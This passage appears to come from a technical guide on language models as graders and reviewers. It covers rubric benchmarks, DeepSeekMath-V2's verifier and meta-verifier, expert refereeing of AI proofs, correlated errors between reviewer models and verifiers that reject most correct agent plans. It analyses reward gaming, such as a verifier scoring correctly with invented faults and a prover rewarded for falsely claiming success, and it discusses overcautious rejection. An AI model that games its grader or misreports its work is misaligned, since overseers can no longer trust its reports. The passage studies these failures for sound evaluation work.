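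In the same experiment, the model trained with the strong grader kept improving on HealthBench, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers overall. HealthBench scores can show that the model has learned to satisfy rubrics other than the ones it was trained on, but HealthBench may have some of the same gaps as the training rubrics.

Physicians who answered HealthBench questions without AI scored 13%, according to Inspect Evals, while those who could use OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 48%. A physician may deal with the main danger in three sentences and stop, and a rubric that mostly rewards what an answer includes gives few points for that, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that unaided physicians give terrible advice.

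HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for length to reduce this effect. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the test, explains that length can influence automatic grading. This can happen even if the grader doesn't prefer long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict when their 21 models compared pairs of answers, but with a rubric, a longer answer has more chances to mention something that earns points. The adjustment discourages padding, but it doesn't penalize a false sentence any more than a true one of the same length.

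A set of questions can also leave out or barely cover some conditions. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 HealthBench conversations about mental health. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of them, suicidal crisis for 4.5% and psychosis for 0.9%, which is about three conversations. A model could handle psychosis badly with almost no effect on its overall score, however good the criteria and the grader are.

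Auditing a random sample of verdicts can reveal a grader's errors but not criteria missing from the rubric, because the auditors would judge each answer by the same incomplete list. To find missing criteria, experts have to read some whole answers without the rubric, decide which they would give to a patient, and compare their choices with the scores. If they prefer the short ankle answer but the long one scored higher, they can add a criterion or change the points.

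## Language models that grade written proofs

A student who cancels the 6s in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct, so an answer checker would accept it. Many theorems don't have a short answer to check at all. An example is the statement that if n² is even, then n is even. Here is an attempt to prove it:

> Suppose n is even, so n = 2k for some whole number k. Then n² = 4k², which is even. This proves the statement.

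The theorem is true and the algebra is right, but the argument proves the converse, that an even n has an even square. A valid proof starts with an odd number, n = 2k + 1, and shows that n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 is odd, so an odd number can't have an even square. Both proofs end with the same statement, so the verifier has to check the argument to tell them apart.

Lean can check proofs written in its own language. Most proofs are in ordinary prose and leave out steps that readers can fill in, so the verifier has to judge which omissions are harmless. For example, a proof can state that 4k² is even without justifying it, but if it leaves out the case of odd n, it leaves out the whole theorem. People can write a general rule about omissions in advance, but applying it takes mathematical judgement, so the verifier is usually a language model.

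### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs and then used its grades to train a model that writes them. Their specification is a scale with three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

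Another rule requires a solution that relies on a result from a paper to prove that result, not just cite it.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample. The verifier then learned from these scores through GRPO, the group-based method used with answer checkers. For each proof it writes an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a score, and its reward is

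reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|).

The format term is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If an expert gave a score of 0 to the proof of the converse and the verifier gives it 0.5, the reward is 0.5.

### A second model to check the faults

This reward compares only the scores. The verifier could give the proof of the converse a score of 0, claiming that 4k² might be odd, and earn the full reward even though the objection is nonsensical. As in the 16/64 example, a correct result is rewarded despite invalid reasoning.

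Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score a set of the verifier's analyses. The experts considered whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the score. A second model, the *meta-verifier*, learned to make the same judgement, and its score became another factor in the verifier's reward:

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's score.

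The table applies both versions to the proof of the converse, assuming that the expert gave it 0 and that the meta-verifier judges correctly.

| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | Reward without the second check | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument proves the converse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4k² might be odd | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No faults | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the second check, the average quality score of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. The increase is limited evidence that the analyses improved, because the meta-verifier assigned the quality scores and the verifier had been trained to raise them. They would probably have risen whether or not experts found the analyses better.

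The second check was meant to make the stated reasons more trustworthy, and there is no sign that it made the verdicts more accurate. It is also better suited to catching invented faults than missed ones, because the meta-verifier can confirm a reported fault by looking at one step but would have to grade the whole proof again to confirm that it has no faults.

### Replacing the experts' labels

As the proof-writing model improved, its remaining errors became subtler and experts needed longer to label them. The researchers first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses for each proof, so that they could review suspected faults instead of searching for them. They then automated the labelling:

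1. The verifier analyses a proof n times independently.
2. Each analysis that reports faults goes through m rounds of meta-verification, and counts as valid if a majority confirm the faults.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets the label 1.
5. The remaining proofs go to human experts, or the researchers discard them.

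This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements, but don't give the rate of agreement.

The fourth step is the riskiest because it treats a failure to find faults as evidence that there are none. This is reasonable if the verifier sometimes detects the fault. Even if it detects a fault only 10% of the time, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. But if the verifier never detects that kind of fault, more analyses won't help. The flawed proof then enters the training data with the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept others like it.

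### How the verifier trains the prover

The proof-writing model, or prover, writes a proof and then grades it on the same scale. Without special training it was a poor judge of its own work, and often called a proof correct when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Its reward therefore covers both tasks:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score).

The proof score comes from the verifier. The self-assessment score is high if the prover's own grade is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves of the prover's reasons. The next table assumes that the format is correct and that the meta-verifier fully approves when the two grades match.

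| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that can't solve a problem earns more by reporting the flaw in its proof than by claiming success, but only if the verifier is right. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a score of 1, the prover earns 0.76 for pointing out the flaw and up to 1.00 for calling the proof correct. The verifier's error therefore rewards the bad proof and adds to the reward if the prover also makes a false claim about it.

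For the final contest problems, the model kept a pool of proofs for each problem, starting with 64, and analysed each proof 64 times. In each round it revised the best proofs using the reported faults, and it stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. They judged the proofs complete for 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

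These expert grades are the strongest evidence in the paper, since several of its other results come from its own verifier. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that for the other problems the model typically identified the real faults. But with only 20 correct passes, even if no wrong proof had passed all 64 checks, the rule for auditing by sampling would show only that at most about 14% of such passes are wrong.

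### How often models and experts agree

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared model graders directly with human ones. They used three sets of model-written proofs of olympiad-level problems, IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench, all graded by experts. In two sets the grades run from 0 to 7, and they counted only a 7 as correct, so some of the proofs counted as wrong have only a small flaw.

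Two of the six models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were frontier models. The other four were smaller open models: GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion. Each model received the problem and the proof, without a reference solution, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers used three prompts and repeated every judgement three times.

Balanced accuracy, which gives correct and wrong proofs equal weight, ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models gave a proof the same verdict in all three runs less often than the frontier models did, by up to about 25 percentage points.

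The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate averaged 13.3 points higher than the frontier models', while false rejection rates differed by an average of only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues describe two common ways a model accepted a flawed proof. It repeated the flawed reasoning and declared it valid, or it supplied a missing argument itself and gave the proof credit for it. A model that adds the odd case to the proof of the converse without saying so would make the second mistake.

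A stricter prompt that demanded step-by-step checking brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

The researchers then had Claude Code, a coding agent, search for prompts that each look for a particular kind of error. One tells the model to find the first false step. Another asks it to repair the proof and to reject the proof if it needed repairs, which exploits the model's tendency to supply missing arguments. Using 12 such prompts together, GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. GPT-5 Mini had identified the errors using reference solutions, and the researchers inspected only 15 of its descriptions.

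Individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so rejecting a proof whenever any of these prompts rejected it would have produced too many false rejections. A second search produced a more balanced verifier that makes 12 calls per proof. Five calls use the same general prompt and seven use specialised ones. A proof passes if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are "correct".

| Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench | Best single prompt | Twelve calls |
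|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.5% | 85.2% |
| Same verdict in all three runs | 76.8% | 92.0% |

This brought the model roughly level with the frontier models, and the gain is credible because the search had used proofs from a different dataset. The result supports the claim that a company can check olympiad proofs without a frontier model if it pays for 12 calls. It doesn't show that small models are as good as large ones, because the frontier models did not get the same 12 calls.

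Software that counts the models' votes also has to distinguish a rejection from a missing verdict. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which two models rejected a proof on its merits and a third returned a technical error. The software recorded all three as rejections, so the result looked unanimous even though one model had given no judgement.

Other comparisons with experts have found that models can grade too generously or too harshly. *QEDBench* (2026) found that some models graded university-level proofs more generously than people did. Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher on average, a large difference given that human graders gave the best proof-writing model an average of only 0.91. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes the opposite mistake. Two experts reviewed 29 errors that a model had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. They overturned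 the other three, where the model had marked proofs as incomplete for omitting cubes. The human proof used for comparison covered cubes, but the propositions concerned only squares.

### OpenAI's First Proof attempts

Competition problems have known solutions and use a fairly standard set of methods. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues set a harder test in *First Proof* (February 2026), with ten problems from their own research. They had an unpublished solution of about five pages or less to each problem, and they posted these solutions in encrypted form. They set no formal grading scheme and wrote that human experts had to assess the proofs because a problem can have several valid ones.

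OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and published its attempts on 14 February. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that, based on expert feedback, six were likely to be correct. On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five.

| Problems | OpenAI's first view | Its view on 20 February |
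|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 | High chance of being correct | High chance of being correct |
| 2 | High chance of being correct | Incorrect |
| 1, 3, 7 and 8 | Some looked promising | Several still under review |

OpenAI changed its mind about its attempt at problem 2, a question in representation theory, after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. The attempt had already passed some checks. During the project, staff passed proofs back and forth between the new model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. They also asked the model to expand some proofs after experts had commented, suggested strategies that had looked promising earlier, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI described the process as a fast sprint and said it was not a properly controlled evaluation.

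So neither a model nor an early expert reading caught the wrong proof. OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's verdict on each attempt, so the model's error rate can't be calculated from this episode. The experts may have had only a few days. Still, the episode suggests that expert review is a weak reference label unless one knows who read the proof and how closely. The organisers had an advantage over other readers because they had solved the problems themselves.

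A proof-writing model's confidence was a much less reliable sign that its proof was correct. The Sociable reports that, in the organisers' own tests, publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some outside submissions nearly impossible to vet, which was one reason they arranged formal refereeing for the next round.

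### What the referees found

In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 specialists graded 39 proofs from four AI systems. Each proof had at least two referees, who did not know which system had written it. Some referees were unsure how to separate adjacent grades, so the organisers told them that a proof with an error or a gap needed only minor revisions if they were confident that an expert could fix it without the correction needing review.

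| Final decision | Proofs |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Rejected | 19 |

Counting the first two categories as passes, 17 of the 39 proofs passed. The referees often noticed that the proofs treated routine steps in meticulous detail and hurried over the hardest one. Several failures were of a kind that would be difficult for a model-based verifier to catch:

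- One proof quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the person who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem.
- Another cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only *almost everywhere*, which allows exceptions on a negligible set. The organisers note that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.
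- A third relied on a supposedly known fact that isn't in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true, but that proving it would take substantial work.

DeepSeekMath-V2's rule against unproved citations would have caught all three. But it would also reject most good research papers, because mathematicians routinely build on published theorems without proving them again. A verifier for research has to look up the cited source, confirm that it contains the theorem and check that the theorem applies.

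A grading model also has to know the conventions that specialists leave unstated. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested model-based checking on 21 proofs and found that models often mistake these conventions for errors. It suggests asking a human expert in such cases. For First Proof submissions, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead tells GPT-5.5 to try to fill a gap itself before reporting it. This should reduce false rejections, but Naik's smaller models accepted flawed proofs because they filled gaps. To limit this risk, the prompt allows only routine steps, though the model still has to decide which steps are routine.

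### What a pass is worth

The value of a passing grade from a model depends heavily on which system wrote the proof. In First Proof's third round, in October 2026, thirty experts again graded each system's solutions to ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines several models, solved nine, GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and Humanize, which uses an open model, solved none.

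The next table combines these results with the formula for pass reliability. The first column of percentages assumes a verifier as accurate as the best one in the study by Naik and colleagues, with errors split evenly, so both error rates are 12.3%. The second assumes that the false acceptance rate rises to 30% on research mathematics. Both columns are illustrations, since nobody measured such a verifier on these proofs.

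| Source of the proofs | Correct before checking | Pass reliability, 12.3% false acceptance | Pass reliability, 30% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, third round | 9 of 10 | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra, third round | 7 of 10 | 94% | 87% |
| All systems, second round | 17 of 39 | 85% | 69% |
| Humanize, third round | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% |

A pass can therefore be good evidence when the prover is strong, although in the first row most of that reliability comes from the prover. With Humanize's proofs, every pass would be a mistake. A mathematician who receives a proof from an unknown source doesn't know which row applies.

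Experts can also misjudge a proof, as problem 2 showed, but they can assess more than whether it is correct. The second-round referees could say whether a gap was repairable, whether an idea was new and whether a proof had copied its argument from an uncredited paper. A passing grade from a model cannot yet replace an expert's reading when others will build on the theorem, but it is probably good enough for choosing which of a hundred attempts an expert should read first.

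The need to choose is growing because proofs are now so cheap to produce. According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts in the third round cost $36, while grading all the systems' solutions took thirty experts two days. OpenAI's collection of 722 manuscripts poses the same problem on a larger scale. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the collection's results had complete Lean proofs, and that within days three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs.

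Experts can save time by starting with the faults a model reports, since confirming one fault is usually quicker than reading a whole proof. But they still need to read closely a random sample of the proofs in which the model finds no faults, for each new field or prover. The threshold of eight votes out of 12 also came from expert-graded olympiad proofs, so using it on research papers requires research papers that experts have graded.

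## A second model as reviewer

A language model that checks a proof, a program or an extracted figure may be a copy of the model that produced it. Anyone planning such a check has to decide how far to separate the verifier from the generator.

Suppose a model extracts an invoice total as 1,480 when the scan shows 1,430. If it reviews the total in the same conversation, its earlier reasoning is still in its context, as it was for the coding agents that checked their own work. A *fresh session* removes that reasoning, but the same model may misread the blurred digit again. A *different model* may read the digit correctly if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Different information*, such as the purchase order, could let the same model notice the error even if it misreads the digit again. Many systems change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

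### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, the second can add anything from a lot to nothing, depending on how often it misses the same errors as the first.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Errors that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 40% (independent) | 16 |
| 70% | 28 |
| 100% | 40 |

The first reviewer leaves 40 errors. An independent second reviewer catches 24 of them, but one that misses 70% of those 40 catches only 12. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is 40% in every row, so testing the reviewers separately can't show which row applies. To find out, someone has to give both reviewers the same outputs with known errors and count the errors both miss.

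Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers share no training. A badly blurred digit is hard for every model, and for a clerk too. The form of an answer can also cause correlated errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* found that a verifier's errors on answers to the same problem were almost uncorrelated when it only had to tidy the format, but had correlations of 0.38 to 0.69 when it had to parse the answer's structure, as with fractions and intervals.

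Repeated votes from one model are especially far from independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models repeatedly choose the better of two answers. For the Qwen3 models, errors in repeated votes had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 on one test. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones (5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.95)). The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

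That last result is a poor test of voting, because when independent voters are each right less than half the time, their majority vote is right less often than one of them alone. Better evidence comes from predictions of such panels' accuracy. Those that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on the same test, while those that allowed for the correlation were off by 0.8. Panels that mixed models from different companies also did worse than independence would predict.

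### How often models agree on a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to the multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

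Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture or a similar size. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had none of these features in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A reviewer from another company may therefore still make many of the same mistakes. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

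The 60% figure probably overstates how similar models are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more than a third of the time. The answer key may also contain mistakes, and two models that are both right would then count as sharing an error.

Still, a reviewer that solves each question itself and accepts only answers that match its own will accept a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake as the generator. Suppose it also fails half of the questions the generator fails, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. Its false acceptance rate is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If it picked at random among three wrong options, the rate would be about 17%.

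Kim and colleagues tested model judges that worked in this way. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted errors they shared. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

### An experiment with 150 planted errors

Reviewing a document is very different from answering multiple-choice questions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 Korean texts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors, such as a false fact or an internal contradiction. Claude and three outside models reviewed the texts under ten arrangements, with three reviews of each text per arrangement, for a total of 900 sessions.

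The main comparison used pairs of reviews, each done in a fresh session that received only the text, not the request that led to it. For each pair, a program counted the planted errors that at least one review found.

| Pair of reviews | All 150 errors | 145 errors, without one text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 (42.7%) | |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 (56.7%) | 82 (56.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | | 76 (52.4%) |

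The last column leaves out a text for which a GPT-5.4 review failed. The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two Claude reviews (95% confidence interval for the gain, 6.7 to 22.0 percentage points). Its lead of 4.1 points over two GPT-5.4 reviews was not significant (−2.1 to 10.3).

The first Claude review found 56 errors. A second Claude review added only 8, while the GPT-5.4 review added 29. Much of that gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different model, because GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, compared with 37 and 29 for the two other Claude reviews. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

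The two models in the mixed pair also tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the planted errors, but 69% of those that Claude missed. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 64% of the errors instead of 56.7%. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share found only to 58.0%.

Reviewing in a fresh session made little difference by itself. Song scored individual reviews with F1, treating any finding that matched no planted error as a false alarm. Claude scored 27.1 when it reviewed a text in the same conversation where it had written the text, and 28.6 in a fresh session, but the difference was not significant. A second review in the same conversation scored 21.7, the only arrangement significantly worse than the fresh session.

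Withholding the original request from the outside models raised F1 by 3.0 points for the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.4's score barely changed. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the gain for Flash falls to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews with no findings. This is at most weak evidence that reviewers can benefit from not knowing what the generator was asked to do, and it doesn't justify withholding a specification that the reviewer has to enforce.

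The best reviewer also depended on the text. On the tutorials, every arrangement with an outside model scored higher than every arrangement with Claude. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored highest. Outside models raised some false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge, for example by reporting that a tool mentioned in the text did not exist.

Song worked alone and reports several serious weaknesses in the data:

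- The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, so Song treats them as unverified.
- Song excluded one run of same-conversation reviews, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song also excluded 14 failed calls to outside models.
- The program that matched findings to errors relied partly on Korean keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English, so the program may have given Claude too little credit.
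- The mixed pair's 56.7% was the highest of several possible pairings of the same reviews, which ranged from 44.7% to 56.7%. Pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%.

The language problem could have inflated the main result, but the planted errors could have reduced it. According to Song's logs, Claude inserted these errors deliberately in separate sessions, and a same-model reviewer might do worse on mistakes that the generator made without noticing. Song also repeated the comparison with published data from early 2024 and found almost no gain from mixing models (0.5 points, with an interval of −1.2 to 2.2).

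### A different reviewer or a better one

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used far more models. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions and had them judge their own solutions, those of related models and those of unrelated ones. Their main measure is

verifier gain = pass reliability − share of outputs that were correct before checking.

If a generator is right 70% of the time, and 85% of the answers a verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Accuracy would rise by roughly that much if the generator tried again until the verifier accepted an answer.

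Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged those of unrelated models. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which had been trained extensively in reasoning, gained almost nothing from checking themselves. One likely reason is that they already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older model families.

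Gain depends partly on how much room there is for improvement, so it isn't a clean measure of independence. A verifier with a false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 10% has a gain of 25.7 points if the generator is right 70% of the time, and 50.4 points if it is right 20% of the time. A strong model that checks unrelated models will mostly be checking weaker ones, so its gain would be larger even if its error rates stayed the same.

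The false acceptance rates are better evidence, since they don't depend directly on how many solutions are wrong. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and related models, but a slightly smaller share from unrelated models. Some of this could still reflect how hard the questions were, because the few errors a strong model makes tend to be on the harder ones.

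Checking helped most with sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and least with factual questions, where the reviewer needs much the same knowledge as the generator.

A different reviewer can also make the output worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and review them without running any code. The reviewer returned either the original program or a revised version, and hidden tests determined whether it was right.

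| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke 5 that had worked. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13, in one case by replacing a working solution with a new design that failed. Both arrangements used two different models, so having a different model review the work can't alone explain the results. Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems, and the simplest explanation is that a reviewer helps when it is a better programmer than the writer. GPT-5.5 also raised its score by 12.9 points by reviewing its own work, but no set of reviewed programs scored higher than Claude's unreviewed ones.

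This result comes from one pair of models on self-contained puzzles, and the instructions may have encouraged rewriting. A reviewer that could only accept or reject would not have broken any programs, though it might have rejected some good ones. If a reviewer is allowed to edit, people can keep the original and run their planned tests on both versions.

### Whether models favour their own mistakes

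*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to judge its own output more favourably than other output. Despite the name, a model may accept its own mistake simply because it makes the same mistake again when it checks.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged, in a fresh session, whether its own answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In a further test, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones, so the 71.0% rate isn't typical of all image questions.

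To separate self-preference from general leniency, the researchers had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for each verifier's leniency and how convincing each generator's errors were, all six favoured their own answers. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when it was the model's own. A model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept between about 70% and 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

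The researchers then had the models answer the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer. In 79.0% of cases, a model repeated the error or gave a compatible answer. Hiding the answer is a common remedy for self-preference, but the model still misreads the image, so it can't help much here.

A narrower question worked better. When a model's second attempt differed from its first, the researchers had it turn the difference into a neutral question about the image. For the invoice, the question might be whether the third digit is a 3 or an 8. A fresh session answered the question without seeing either attempt, and its answer determined the verdict. This test withdrew 23.9% of the false acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones. It can't help when both attempts contain the same error.

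Guey and Bougault (2026) reached an apparently opposite result in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. Four mid-range models wrote texts under exact instructions, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A program found drafts that broke an instruction and confirmed that a small edit would fix each one. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the original conversation, and a different model judged the same edit in a new conversation.

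Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval of −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign that models rejected valid edits more often when the draft was their own. The study could have missed a small effect. The comparison also depends on how strict the other models were, and their rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on which model's drafts they judged.

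The two findings are compatible because the tasks are different. In the medical study, a model had to notice that it had misread an image. In the editing study, the model was given the correction and only had to recognise it as an improvement. Together the studies suggest that shared blind spots are a bigger problem than a model's preference for its own work, at least where there is a right answer. If so, hiding who wrote an output is a weak safeguard, and giving the reviewer new evidence or a more specific question is a better one. Neither study covers judgements of style or overall quality, where earlier research had found self-preference.

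### How much to check at once

People also have to decide how much work a reviewer should check in each call. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) examines this for agents that plan actions such as refunds and exchanges, where a verifier must approve the plan before the agent carries it out. Checking eight actions in one call costs less than checking them one by one, and might seem safer because the verifier has more context.

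The researchers made pairs of plans that differed only in the last action. One plan ended with the right action, and the other with a wrong but technically possible one, such as cancelling another customer's order. They showed the verifier the last one, two, three, five or eight actions of each plan. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B on retail tasks. J is Youden's index, the share of wrong plans caught minus the share of correct plans rejected.

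| Actions per check | Wrong plans caught | Correct plans rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.04 |

When the verifier checked eight actions at a time, it mostly became stricter, not more accurate, and rejected nearly everything, so the second column alone makes this setting look better than it is. If 900 of 1,000 plans are correct, the two-action check accepts about 726 correct plans and 20 wrong ones, for a pass reliability of 97%. The eight-action check accepts about 58 correct plans and 3 wrong ones, for a pass reliability of 95%. It catches more errors but blocks almost all the useful work.

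All six models in the study had their highest J at one or two actions, both in retail and in a second setting with longer programs. On single retail actions, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 98.5% of the wrong ones and rejected 3.2% of the correct ones, but with eight actions it rejected every plan.

The main cause in retail was missing evidence. Suppose an agent plans to look up an order and then refund it. The verifier can check the refund's order number against the lookup result only if the lookup has already run, so it can't make this check when it has to approve both steps beforehand. The researchers instructed the models not to treat a missing result as an error, but the models did so more often as the plans got longer. When the researchers supplied the missing results, Llama's rejections of correct eight-action plans fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and J rose from 0.04 to 0.49. Missing results explained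 less of the problem in the second setting.

The retail percentages for correct plans are rough because there were only 31 such plans, but the second setting had 200 and showed the same rise in rejections. The table may also overstate how well long checks work, since the error always came last. When the researchers moved the error to the fourth of eight actions, a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B, caught only 23.7% of the errors, though it caught all of them when they came last.

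The results used to fill the gaps came from completed runs, so a verifier wouldn't normally have them before approving a whole plan. A company could get many of them by letting the agent do harmless lookups on its own and requiring approval only before an action that would change something.
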